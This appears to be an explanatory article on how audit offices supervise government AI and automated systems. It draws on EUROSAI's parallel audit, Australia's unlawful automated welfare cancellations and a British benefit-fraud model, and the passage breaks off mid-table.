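# Can periodic audits supervise government AI that is continuously updated or acts as an agent?

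## How governments audit AI, and what updates and agents change

Audit offices, formally called supreme audit institutions, examine government on behalf of the legislature and are independent of the ministers and agencies they audit. Examples include Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) and the United States' Government Accountability Office (GAO). These offices usually conduct periodic audits, in which they examine an agency, its accounts or one of its programmes at intervals, often once a year, and then report on a past period or on the situation on a certain date. Most of this checking is ex post, meaning that it happens after decisions have taken effect.

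Governments now use AI in the work that audit offices examine. Twelve European audit offices asked about this use for the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the organisation of European audit offices. All eight countries that answered had AI projects running or in preparation in finance and the economy, and five had them in labour, welfare and social services.

Suppose auditors examined a benefits system last spring. The system scores each claim for signs of error or fraud, and officials open the files with the highest scores first. The auditors compared the scores for a sample of claims with what officials later found, and judged the error rate acceptable. In the autumn, the company that supplies the system's model replaced it with a newer one. The auditors' report reached parliament that winter. The report may be accurate about last spring, but a legislator can learn much less from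 it about whether the system treats claimants properly today. How much less depends on what else changed along with the model. The problem is worse if the new system also searches records, queries other departments and writes to claimants by itself. Can periodic audits still supervise such a system?

### Who checks a government system

The agency that uses the system, called the deployer, makes the first checks itself. The company that develops or supplies the system or its model is called the provider. The deployer's managers decide who tests a new version before launch, which staff may override a result and who signs off a change. An internal audit unit then tests whether those controls work and reports to the agency's leadership. Staff in both roles can look at the system on any working day, but they work for the agency whose results they are judging.

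*Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) describes the audit office's control as external, unlike the internal and prior checks that public bodies make on themselves, and as independent of the body under audit. The office reports its results to the legislature. In some countries, including Spain and France, the same institution can also recover misused public money, but an office such as the NAO makes recommendations and has to persuade public bodies to follow them.

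Unlike an auditor, an ombudsman starts with a complaint from someone who thinks an authority has treated them badly. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has a separate chapter on AI, and in the report's foreword the ombudsman describes defending citizens' rights as central to the job. A complaint can expose a fault that an auditor's sample missed, but only if the person affected realises that something went wrong.

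Legislators use audit findings to press agencies to act. The NAO published 61 value-for-money reports in 2025–26 and supported 57 sessions of Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). The government accepted, wholly or in part, 96% of the NAO's recommendations in the six years to March 2025. But acceptance doesn't guarantee action, and agencies can take years to carry out a recommendation.

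### From the choice of subject to the follow-up

Most questions about an AI system belong in a performance audit, which tests whether a programme works and is worth its cost, rather than a financial audit, which tests whether accounts are right. INTOSAI's *GUID 3920* (2025), the performance audit guidance from the world organisation of audit offices, has four parts, which cover planning the audit, conducting it, reporting, and following up earlier findings. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) describes the steps in more detail for the officials it audits, including which steps take the most time.

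An audit starts with the choice of a subject. Nobody can direct Australia's auditor-general to do a particular audit, though the law requires the auditor-general to consider Parliament's priorities. The office published 102 potential topics for 2024–25 and aimed to finish 48 reports. The ANAO's *Snapshot* records that it finished 44, about a third of them on subjects it took up during the year. In the United States, audit requests come from members and committees of Congress, according to GAO's *The Report Process*.

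The European Court of Auditors' *Our activities in 2025* (2026) separates recurrent audits, such as the yearly audit of the EU's accounts, from non-recurrent ones on topics that the court selects. Audits of AI systems are normally non-recurrent. So "periodic" describes the audit office's overall schedule, but the office may audit any one AI system only once in ten years, or never.

Once the Australian audit office has picked a subject, its staff define the audit's objective, scope and criteria, and notify the head of the agency by letter that the audit has begun. After an opening meeting, the auditors expect unrestricted access to the agency's IT systems and records, and generally expect documents within five working days of a request. They interview staff, watch them work and may search email accounts. When they have most of their evidence, they send the agency their preliminary findings,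 and the agency has ten working days to reply. After an exit meeting, the auditor-general sends the agency a proposed report, which it has 28 days to answer, and the final version goes to Parliament. The two comment periods can add six weeks to the time spent drafting, and the evidence gets older in the meantime.

An ANAO audit takes an average of about 10 months from planning to publication, according to the office's guide for officials. For 2024–25, the office reports about 11 months and an average cost of A$571,000. Other offices report similar or longer times. GAO needs about three months to design an audit and issues its report about two weeks after the agency has commented, though the members of Congress who asked for the work can delay its release for up to 30 more days. Canada's audit office told Parliament around 2011, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that a typical performance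 audit took 12 to 18 months and 6,000 to 8,000 hours of staff time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2018/1046 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), since replaced, generally limited the Court of Auditors to 13 months for a special report.

Following up on audits takes even longer. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors checked on the recommendations in its 2021 reports. The institutions concerned had carried out, fully or in most respects, 76% of the 234 recommendations it followed up from special reports. The National Audit Office of Lithuania has examined how its government manages AI and recommended better coordination, data management and training. According to its *International audit* (2026), the government plans some of the resulting measures for 2026–27 and others, including adding AI risks to cybersecurity assessments, for 2028–2030.

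The audited agency learns of problems before the report is published because auditors discuss them as they find them. ANAO saw improvements during the audit in 89% of its 2024–25 cases. GAO will brief the members of Congress who requested an audit at any point during it. The public and most of the legislature wait for the report.

### What a reader of an audit takes for granted

Relying on a past audit means assuming that the system, the way officials use it and the law around it have changed little since the auditors examined them. This is usually a fair assumption for a grant scheme or a building programme, because changing one takes a formal decision and often months of work. For an AI system, the assumption can fail in three ways, and each can happen without the others. The benefits system from the opening will serve as the example.

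The model can change. For example, the provider may retire the old model and send the agency's requests to its successor, which processes scanned medical letters better but gives higher scores to claims filled in through an interpreter. The agency's staff see the same screen as before. This is product drift, the replacement, redirection or retirement of the model behind a service. In version drift, a model behaves differently while its name and stated version stay the same. Even retraining that looks modest can matter a good deal. Matt Stroud, who writes on AI governance, points out in the ECA Journal (2026), the magazine of the European Court of Auditors, that the same training method produces dramatically different systems when developers run it on different data.

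Governments often do not control the timing of such changes. In the European parallel audit, all eleven countries that answered relied on outside providers for cloud and computing services. Of the nine countries that described who develops language technology for their national languages, five used an external provider, three combined government and external work, and one had the government do it alone.

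The law or the population can change while the software stays the same. If parliament raises the limit on claimants' savings, a model trained on claims that officials decided under the old limit will keep flagging people who now qualify. An influx of claimants from a trade that had rarely claimed before could cause similar errors.

An agency can also change how it uses a model. Auditors might examine a score that only sets the order in which officials read files, with every file still being read. A year later, the agency could be short of staff and start suspending payments automatically when the score is above a certain level. The model and the law would be the same, but a false alarm that once took ten minutes of an official's time would now leave a claimant without money for rent. The auditors' error rate would still be correct, but it wouldn't measure the harm to claimants.

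In all three cases, a fault that begins the day after fieldwork ends runs until someone other than the auditor notices it.

### Agents, logs and the difference between monitoring and auditing

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, calling other software or sending messages, without approval for each one. The scoring model in the benefits example gives each claim a score, so an auditor can check a few hundred claims and their scores. An agent handling the same claims might read a claim, look up the applicant's earnings in a tax database, decide that two figures conflict, write to the employer and put the payment on hold. It could make a mistake at any of those steps, and a decision that looks reasonable may rest on the record of another person with the same name. The agent may also take different steps the next time, so an auditor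 can't easily reconstruct what happened by running the task again.

The auditor therefore depends on records. A log is an automatic record of events, such as an agent querying the tax database at 10:42. A trace links all the steps an agent took on one task, so a reader can follow the task from the claim to the letter. If nobody switched logging on, or somebody deleted the logs after thirty days, an auditor who arrives later has very little to examine. Weak records already slow down ordinary audits, and ANAO complains that agencies often fail to store documents in the proper systems. Some of an agent's records may also sit with the provider rather than the agency, but audit offices may still be able to obtain them. Across its 2024–25 performance audits, ANAO used its formal powers to obtain information 11 times, and one of those notices went to a private service provider.

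Continuous monitoring is ongoing measurement of a running system by the body that operates it. Continuous auditing is automated, near-real-time checking of a system against audit criteria, with results meant for an auditor. Both can use the same logs, but they differ in who chooses what to measure and who receives the results.

If the share of wrongly suspended payments rises in the month when the minister has promised to clear the backlog, the manager who sees the chart first has a reason to wait for another month of data. An outside auditor does not have that incentive. But an auditor who designs the agency's alarms and decides when to act on them becomes part of the operation and cannot credibly judge it later. The operator therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone independent has to do the auditing, which includes checking whether the monitoring is any good.

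### The parallel audit by twelve European offices

Twelve national audit offices examined how well prepared their governments were for AI: those of Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Israel's office coordinated the work and announced the joint report on 30 March 2026 (State Comptroller of Israel, 2026). The report is probably the best single source on where European audit offices stand on the subject.

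The offices chose nine topics by vote, ranging from national strategies and budgets to security, staffing and government projects. They wrote more than 92 questions on these topics, asking for a yes or no, a number or a description. To compare countries, they grouped the free-text answers under common terms. Not every office could answer every question. Most of the published percentages are based on answers from five to eleven countries, so where only six answered, each country accounts for 17 percentage points.

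Five of the ten countries that answered the question on guidelines had published rules or guidance for AI in government. Yet every responding country had a dedicated body to oversee the development and implementation of AI regulation. Governments seem to have found it easier to assign responsibility for oversight than to issue guidance to officials.

The offices were most critical of testable assurance, meaning checks whose results others can verify. Six of eight countries had ethical guidance on matters such as bias, discrimination and privacy, but only two of nine required developers of AI systems for public use to carry out a bias audit before launch. EUROSAI concluded that ethical principles are often not backed by consistent testing. The offices recommended checks before deployment, ongoing monitoring and clear accountability. Where an outside company supplies the language technology,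 they want governments to decide who is responsible for updates, performance monitoring and documentation before expanding its use.

Other answers bear more directly on supervision between audits. Only 44% of the countries had any mechanism for monitoring and evaluating the results of AI projects. Five of six governments said they used productivity or savings as indicators, and two of six said they used accuracy or other measures of model performance. Half of the ten governments that answered had never surveyed which parts of government use AI, so auditors there have no list from which to choose what to audit.

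The study examines national preparedness. Its joint questions did not call for testing individual models or following particular decisions, and agents were not among its nine topics. The study also illustrates how audit findings can become dated. The project began in May 2024, the first findings came in that December and the last in October 2025, so the answers were between five and fifteen months old by publication. That delay probably matters little for answers about budgets or responsible bodies, but an answer about which model a ministry is running could easily be useless by then.

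### Wrong instrument, or one layer among several

Critics of periodic audits can argue that they are too slow. An audit that takes 11 months will often describe a model that the provider has already replaced, and an agent can repeat a mistake in thousands of cases before an audit begins. A favourable report may even do harm, because ministers will keep citing it after the system has changed. Audits also need scarce staff. Every responding country in the parallel audit reported a shortage of AI experts, and it is hard to justify having them describe last year's system when they could be building automated checks on this year's. On this view, the money should go into live testing, continuous auditing and change triggers, which are rules that require a new review whenever a system changes in a stated way, regardless of the audit schedule. Peru and Italy already have outside auditors check some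 work while it is still going on.

The opposing view is that periodic audits are one necessary layer of oversight among several. Monitoring only covers what the operator decided to measure, and five in six governments chose productivity. Someone outside has to ask whether those are the right measures, whether the law allows the system, and whether anybody responds to alerts. Answering these questions takes interviews, contracts and internal papers, which a dashboard doesn't include. The weeks allowed for comment slow the process, but they let an agency correct factual errors before Parliament relies on the findings. Defenders of this view have to concede that audits depend on the other layers, because if an agency keeps no logs and monitors nothing, an auditor can report little beyond that fact.

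Much of the disagreement is about where most of the serious faults arise. A yearly audit will miss most faults inside the model if the provider can replace the model overnight. It can usually catch faults in the arrangements around the model, such as who approved a new use, whether the contract requires the provider to announce updates, and whether anyone read the alerts, because these tend to change slowly. But it can do so only if the agency kept the records.

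## Australia's automated welfare penalties: how harm built up between checks

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job searches, and a large IT system applies many of the penalties automatically. The system follows rules that people wrote. It does not use machine learning, and no supplier replaced a model inside it. In April 2022 Parliament changed the law behind one of the penalties, but the agencies in charge did not update the software and unlawfully cancelled people's payments for the next 27 months.

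The case is simpler than one involving a modern AI model, but it is unusually well documented. The known dates allow an estimate of how much harm built up before anyone noticed the fault and how much afterwards.

### How "must" became "may"

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on the financial penalties. Private companies called employment service providers set most people's tasks and record their failures. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated after DEWR reported the problem, and its report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), is the main account of what went wrong.

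A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits the provider checks whether the person is able to meet the requirements, and after five Services Australia checks again. If Services Australia decides the person is able to meet them, the person enters the Penalty Zone, where the next failure costs a week's payment and the one after that costs two weeks'. A third failure there ends the payment, and the person has to apply again and gets nothing for four weeks. That is usually the eighth failure overall, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*. The main unemployment benefit normally pays between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, below the A$978 poverty line that the Commonwealth Ombudsman cites for a single adult, so few recipients are likely to have savings to cover lost payments.

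Until 8 April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty once they were satisfied that someone had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment then replaced "must" with "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response even when the person had no excuse. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

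The software had no step for the second question. It cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse. The officials did not consider the second question separately either.

DEWR had drafted the amendment believing it would bring the law into line with existing practice, so it planned no changes to how it worked. Its policy team thought the legal team knew how the automation worked, while the legal team thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the new provisions were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

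In April 2021, a year before the law changed, Services Australia staff asked what removing "must" would mean and called it "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it expected no changes to policy or process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. It could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that view. The bill went to Parliament a month later, as a small part of a much larger package that both agencies were rushing to prepare.

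### Why the quality checks passed

Both agencies had many checks. DEWR reviewed demerits and the histories of people close to a penalty, trained decision-makers, and tested the software before each release. But the software tests compared the code with DEWR's business rules, its written instructions for how the system should behave. Software that followed a business rule would pass even if the rule no longer matched the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no assurance that DEWR's tests compared the system with the legislation.

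Services Australia's quality checks covered whether decisions had support in legislation, and it had a team that investigated serious harm to individual customers. The Ombudsman thought neither was likely to have found the fault, because the agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. A checker who shared that assumption would see an official's finding, a recorded failure and a cancelled payment, and would find nothing wrong. The agreement between Services Australia and DEWR added little, since it only required Services Australia to supply case studies when DEWR asked for them. DEWR's audit and risk committee also received notice of new legislation twice a year, but the fault persisted.

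As a safeguard, Parliament also used the 2022 Act to require DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as fairness, human rights and transparency. DEWR delayed the framework after the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare scheme, to keep it consistent with the government's wider work on automated decisions. The Ombudsman did not accept this as a reason for a delay of more than three years, because DEWR could have issued a framework and revised it later. In late October 2026, DEWR was still considering public comments on a draft.

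The checks would have missed the problem even if DEWR had run them every night, because the software would have passed the same tests each time.

### Seventeen months to notice, ten months to stop

Outside lawyers found the fault in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The detection lag, the time from the start of a fault to its discovery, was about 17 months. The response lag, the time from discovery until the harm stopped, was almost ten months more.

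DEWR took nearly six weeks to ask formally for legal advice. It received a draft in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. The final advice arrived in September. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the draft gave DEWR enough reason to act well before July, but left open whether it should have stopped as soon as the lawyers raised the risk. By continuing the cancellations, DEWR passed the risk of being wrong to the people losing their payments. It did not publicly announce the pause, and it did not tell the Ombudsman until late November.

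DEWR and Services Australia unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those identified as affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment programme, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. After the July pause, automated decisions under a neighbouring section of the law wrongly stopped payments to another 45 people. DEWR did not pause those decisions until 24 September.

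### The repair that caused another fault

The same IT system also had two errors of a more familiar kind, which kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long. They affected 1,165 people, some of whom incurred penalties they should not have faced. DEWR's IT staff identified the first error in April 2020, but the department misjudged it because the government had suspended the compulsory tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic, as DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) records. Assurance staff did not find that people were receiving wrongful penalties until July 2023. DEWR released fixes in August and September.

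Those fixes created another error, which sometimes kept people in the Penalty Zone after they had successfully challenged the demerit that put them there. Routine assurance work found this in February 2024 and DEWR fixed it in April, by which time the system had applied 99 wrongful penalties to 73 people. In May staff found another fault, dating from 2018, which had put 88 people in the Penalty Zone while Services Australia was still assessing whether they could meet their requirements. DEWR counted 1,326 people affected by these errors and repaid about 1,280 of them a total of A$1.23 million.

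The detection and response times for the oldest error depend on what counts as detection. If DEWR detected it in April 2020, detection took 21 months and the response took 40. If detection means understanding that people were losing money, it took five years and the response took about a month. The total delay is about five years either way, so the choice of definition makes no difference to a person wrongly penalised in 2022. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a review that the government commissioned in December 2024, uses the second definition and describes the original faults as undetected for over five years.

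Deloitte reviewed the code, documents and governance, and interviewed staff. Its work was advisory and did not follow Australian auditing standards, so it carries no formal audit opinion. Deloitte reissued the report in September 2025 to correct faulty citations and an error-ridden summary of a court case, and said the findings were unaffected. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026. The central findings agree with the Ombudsman's, and DEWR accepted that the two sets of findings had much in common, so the corrections are probably not a reason to doubt them.

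Deloitte objected to calling these errors "defects" because the software had mostly done what its builders told it to do, and the builders had mistranslated the policy. The documents given to the reviewers listed more than 370 business rules but did not consistently link each rule to the section of law or the policy behind it. They also mixed rules about people's eligibility with rules that programmers had added to keep the system running. Over the years DEWR had made many changes through hard coding and emergency fixes, and it had not always followed its own policies on regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. Under those conditions, one would expect repairs to introduce new faults. Deloitte also blamed a shortage of money for maintenance, though it did not think this explained everything.

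Because the links between law and code were missing, staff had to reverse-engineer why the system had penalised someone from the code and related records. An outside auditor would have had to do the same before testing anything, which makes each audit slower and more expensive. Deloitte found no record of human decision-making where the law required an official to use discretion, and it declined to give assurance that the framework worked properly or matched the law.

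### Compensation

By 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. DEWR first used its records to identify people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly, and repaid them. The others had to send evidence about their circumstances, in some cases from more than three years earlier. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged this approach to compensation neither fair nor reasonable.

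DEWR first contacted the people affected in June 2025, eleven months after the pause. Its first letter left out the date of the cancellation and the reason for it. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning people that their next failure might end their payment, although such cancellations had stopped in July 2024.

DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it. The Point (2026) reported that the government set aside A$44 million to fix known problems in the system, most of it for human decision-makers. In October 2026 DEWR began inviting people affected by incorrect cancellations to claim for financial and non-financial losses. The penalties for persistent failures are still off. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, said they would stay off until the department had human decision-making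 and other safeguards in place, which he expected in early 2027.

Two other powers resumed on 26 October 2026, including the power to cancel payments when people fail to reconnect with employment services within four weeks. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and other groups objected that DEWR had not answered their questions. The Centre said more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the resumed rules in a single year before the pause. At that rate, over 6,600 a month, a similar fault in this part of the system could do as much damage in a week as the 2022 fault did in two years.

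### The argument from accumulated harm

Ex post audit can stop future harm and help repair past harm, but it cannot prevent what has already happened. This is the basic case against relying on it for automated decisions. The size of the problem depends on how quickly the harm builds up and how long it continues:

Harm = rate × (detection lag + response lag)

In the Australian case, 964 people lost payments over about 27 months, or roughly 36 a month. At that average rate, about 600 lost them before the lawyers raised the problem, and about 360 while DEWR was deciding what to do. The table shows how many people the fault would have affected with different delays.

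| Scenario | Detection lag | Response lag | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 17 months | 10 months | 964 |
| DEWR pauses on receiving the draft advice | 17 months | 6 months | about 820 |
| A check after a year, then an immediate pause | 12 months | none | about 430 |
| Discovery after a month, same slow response | 1 month | 10 months | about 390 |
| Discovery after a month, pause a month later | 1 month | 1 month | about 70 |

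These figures assume that cancellations happened at an even rate, which is unlikely to be exactly true. If more of them came towards the end, the slow response caused more of the harm. The figures also count every unlawful cancellation, although some people might have lost their payment even if the decision had been lawful. Counting only the 651 cases in which DEWR had recommended compensation by December 2025 would lower the rate to about 24 a month but would not change the comparison between the scenarios.

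If continuous checking finds a fault within a month but the government takes ten months to act, the result is only slightly better than a yearly check followed by an immediate pause. Both are far worse than finding the fault and acting on it quickly.

### How often should auditors look?

More frequent audits shorten the detection lag but cost more, so there should be a best interval between them. Suppose each audit costs c, auditors return every T months, faults occur at an average rate of L per month, and each fault does harm worth h per month until an audit finds it. Assume for now that every audit finds every existing fault and that the agency fixes it at once.

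The audits cost c/T per month. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two audits, so on average it runs for half the interval, T/2, and does harm of hT/2. With L faults a month, the expected harm is LhT/2 per month. The total monthly cost is therefore

c/T + LhT/2

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives c/T² = Lh/2, and so

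T = √(2c/(Lh))

This works when there is seldom more than one fault between checks. Two faults active at the same time may hurt the same people, in which case their harms can't simply be added.

Suppose an audit costs A$100,000, one fault occurs every 24 months, and each fault causes A$108,000 of harm a month. The harm figure is based on 36 people a month at A$3,000 each, about double the average repayment, to allow for debts, late fees and distress. The best interval between audits is then about 6.7 months. At that interval, audits and the harm between them each average A$15,000 a month. Auditing once a year instead would raise the total only from A$30,000 to about A$35,000 a month. With four times as many faults, the best interval halves to 3.3 months.

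Some of the guesses behind this result affect it a lot. If the harm is only the A$1,445 that the average person got back, the interval rises to about 9.6 months. If each audit costs A$571,000, ANAO's average, the interval rises to about 16 months. But if a fault made all of the 6,600 monthly cancellations under the resumed rules wrong, at A$1,445 each, the A$100,000 audit would be worth doing about every three weeks. No audit office works on such a schedule. For systems that make that many decisions, the formula implies using cheap automated checks, with full audits at longer intervals to examine what those checks can't.

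Frequent software changes push in the same direction, since every update is another chance to introduce a fault and so raises L.

Audits can miss faults, which the average detection lag of T/2 does not account for. If each audit finds the fault with probability p, the average lag grows to T(1/p − 1/2). An audit that catches a fault half the time leaves it running for one and a half intervals on average, and the best interval in the first illustration falls to just under four months. As p approaches zero, the lag grows without limit. DEWR's release tests had almost no chance of finding the 2022 fault, so running them more often would have added cost and found nothing. A test that compared the rules with the current law could have been run far less often and still done better.

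### Response lag remains whatever the audit schedule

Now suppose that the agency takes R months to stop the harm after the audit finds it. The monthly cost becomes

c/T + Lh(T/2 + R)

The new term, LhR, doesn't contain T, so the best audit interval stays the same, and more frequent audits don't reduce the harm done during the response. In the illustration, harm during a ten-month response comes to A$45,000 a month, more than the A$30,000 for audits and undetected harm combined. Cutting the response to one month would save A$40,500 a month. Even free, continuous audits that caught every fault at once would save only A$30,000 a month.

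An audit office's own procedures can add to this delay if the agency waits for the final report before acting on a serious fault, because the months of drafting and comment then count as part of R. Finishing the report does no extra harm if the agency acts as soon as the auditors mention the fault.

The power to stop a system is therefore at least as important as the schedule for checking it. An agency could decide in advance who may pause automated penalties and how much legal doubt justifies a pause. Pausing may block some lawful penalties and interrupt a scheme that Parliament wanted to operate. But the agency can often impose a wrongly paused penalty later, whereas later repayment cannot undo four weeks without income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended a plan for dealing with errors that have large and immediate effects, including ways to compensate people in bulk instead of case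 by case.

### What audits after the event still do

The arithmetic leaves out some benefits of ex post audit. Officials who expect an auditor may take more care, so faults would arise less often. That effect is hard to measure, and it was probably weak here because both agencies believed they were following the law. Still, an official at Services Australia who expected to explain the decision to an auditor might have recorded why the agency dropped its question about "must", and might have noticed while writing that the reason was poor.

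Audits and investigations also help people get compensation and make agencies correct their systems. In Australia, more than 600 people received some compensation, though it came late, and DEWR offered to consider wider losses after the Ombudsman's criticism. Stopping the cancellations mattered even more, because at the old rate they would have affected about as many people again by the end of October 2026. But these benefits don't shorten the period in which the first 964 people lost their payments.

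The case is evidence of how harm builds up when an agency's own checks repeat its mistake. It is not a fair test of an independent audit office, because none of the checks the Ombudsman describes from before September 2023 was an outside audit of the cancellations. Whether a yearly outside audit would have found the fault depends on what the auditors compared.

### Complaints as an earlier warning

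People harmed by a fault may discover it long before the next audit is due. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz used the term "police patrols" for oversight in which members of the US Congress look for problems themselves, and "fire alarms" for oversight in which citizens and interest groups raise them. They argued that Congress had good reasons to prefer fire alarms, which take less of legislators' time and direct their attention to violations that somebody minds. A periodic audit is a kind of police patrol, and a good complaints system could cut the delay in detecting faults to weeks.

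Advocacy groups had warned about automated penalties since 2018, and again while Parliament considered the 2022 amendments, but they did not identify this fault. To complain about it, someone who had lost a payment would have needed to know that Parliament had changed one word in a long Act and that nobody had considered the new question in their case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Services Australia's letters did not explain penalty decisions well enough, and that both agencies gave unclear information about how to complain or ask for a review. Many of the people affected were also dealing with illness, homelessness or difficulty reading, which makes it harder to complain even when the letter is clear.

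The Australian Council of Social Service, an advocacy body, raised possible unlawful cancellations with the Ombudsman in December 2024, but DEWR's secretary had written to the Ombudsman about them two days earlier. Complaints work better for faults that people can see, such as a payment that stops after the wrong number of days, but someone still has to look for patterns. The Ombudsman found that a high rate of providers' decisions were overturned, and recommended that DEWR use those figures and its complaints data to spot wider problems.

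### Monitoring a system that had not changed

Continuous monitoring doesn't depend on an auditor or a complaint, but a monitor that watches for changed behaviour would have missed this problem. The law changed between 7 and 9 April 2022, while the software kept cancelling the same payment in response to the same official finding. Any comparison between the system's past and present behaviour would therefore have looked normal.

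InnovationAus' *Govt's employment tech raises legal doubts* reported that DEWR was running daily assurance checks by February 2025. Daily checks help catch errors like the one the 2023 repair introduced, which took about half a year to find. They would have caught the 2022 fault only if somebody had first updated the standard they tested against.

Rules that require a new review when a system changes, such as those in the EU AI Act, have a similar gap if they cover only changes to the software. In this case, the amendment to the law needed to trigger the review. If DEWR had kept a list linking each business rule to its section of the law, staff could have looked up the amended section, found the rule that cancelled payments automatically, and seen that it ignored the discretion that the word "may" gave officials. That would probably have taken a few days. An outside examiner reviewing the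 change as it happened, as concurrent auditors do, could have asked to see where on the screen an official could choose not to cancel.

An ordinary auditor could have asked the same question later after comparing a single file with the amended section. Many software faults affect a small share of cases and require a large sample to find, but this one affected every cancellation for persistent failures.

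## A British benefit-fraud model under yearly audit

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, uses a machine-learning model to flag requests for money that may be fraudulent. Outside auditors have known about the model since its first year in use, and the National Audit Office (NAO) and Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts have returned to it repeatedly since 2022. DWP runs the model without an outside supplier and decides when it changes, so it is easier to audit yearly than a model that a supplier can replace overnight.

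### From a request to a refusal

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance of up to the full estimated amount and repay it later. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. Applicants once had to prove their circumstances in person. After DWP began taking applications online, a 2020 NAO report found about 100,000 suspected false claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) traces the model to that report.

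DWP trained the model on past requests whose outcomes it knew. Since May 2022 the model has scored new requests for likelihood of fraud. If the score is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment and an official reviews the evidence, then approves or refuses the advance. The official doesn't see the score or know that the model made the referral, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). DWP also sends officials some requests that the model rated as low risk, so they can't assume that every request they review is suspicious. Anyone refused an advance can ask again, and their Universal Credit claim continues separately. When officials approve a flagged request, the check typically delays the payment by one day.

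The low-risk requests are also useful to an auditor because officials judge them without knowing the score, which lets DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses.

Much less is public about how the model changes. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the transparency record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), commits the department to retraining the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. The National Audit Office adds that DWP feeds new data and officials' decisions back into the algorithm, so it has to keep reassessing the algorithm's fairness. But DWP withholds the model's version, architecture and training data because it says they could help fraudsters. Without a version number or a retraining date, an outsider can't tell whether two yearly results describe the same model, or whether one year's result is an average over two models.

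### Three years to the first detailed figures

The public learned of the model in July 2022, from DWP's accounts and the NAO's report on them. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* describes this as probably the first confirmation that DWP used machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* covers another early NAO report on the accounts, which recorded that DWP was analysing the model's fairness every week. DWP did not share the results of this analysis.

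The committee asked DWP to report to Parliament every year on how its data analytics affected vulnerable claimants and groups protected by equality law. DWP carried out a fairness analysis in early 2024, but in that year's annual report it said only that the results raised no "immediate concerns". DWP argued that publishing more would make the model less effective against fraud. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, called this weak compliance in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity obtained the 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

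In January 2025 the committee said it was still worried about the effect on protected groups and vulnerable people, and recommended that DWP share the 2024 results. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* says the committee drew on the charity's evidence and DWP responded by promising to publish its bias analysis. DWP briefed members of the committee privately in June. On 17 July it published a much more detailed analysis, covering 2024–25, and the Department for Work and Pensions (2025) wrote to the committee about it the next day.

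Three years had passed since the NAO's first report on the model, and about a year and a half since DWP's own analysis had found disparities. Pressure from the committee clearly mattered, as did the work of a charity that used freedom of information law and gave the committee evidence. It is hard to say how much the auditors would have achieved without the charity.

In its *Report on Accounts* (2025), the National Audit Office (NAO) announced a wider study of overpayments, which it published that October. The study made the model's savings public and drew Parliament's attention to the groups that the model flags too often. But its findings on fairness relied on DWP's own analysis, and none of its six recommendations was for DWP to retrain the model or test it on more groups.

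### Who was flagged, and who was then refused

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paper *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests for advances that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. If someone made several requests, DWP included one at random. For each group, it calculated the share of requests that the model flagged and the share of those flagged requests that officials refused. It then divided each share by the same figure for a comparison group, so a ratio of 2 means that the group's requests were flagged, or its flagged requests refused, at twice the comparison group's rate. DWP regards ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 as too close to 1 to be notable.

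| Group | Comparison group | Flagged by the model | Refused once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
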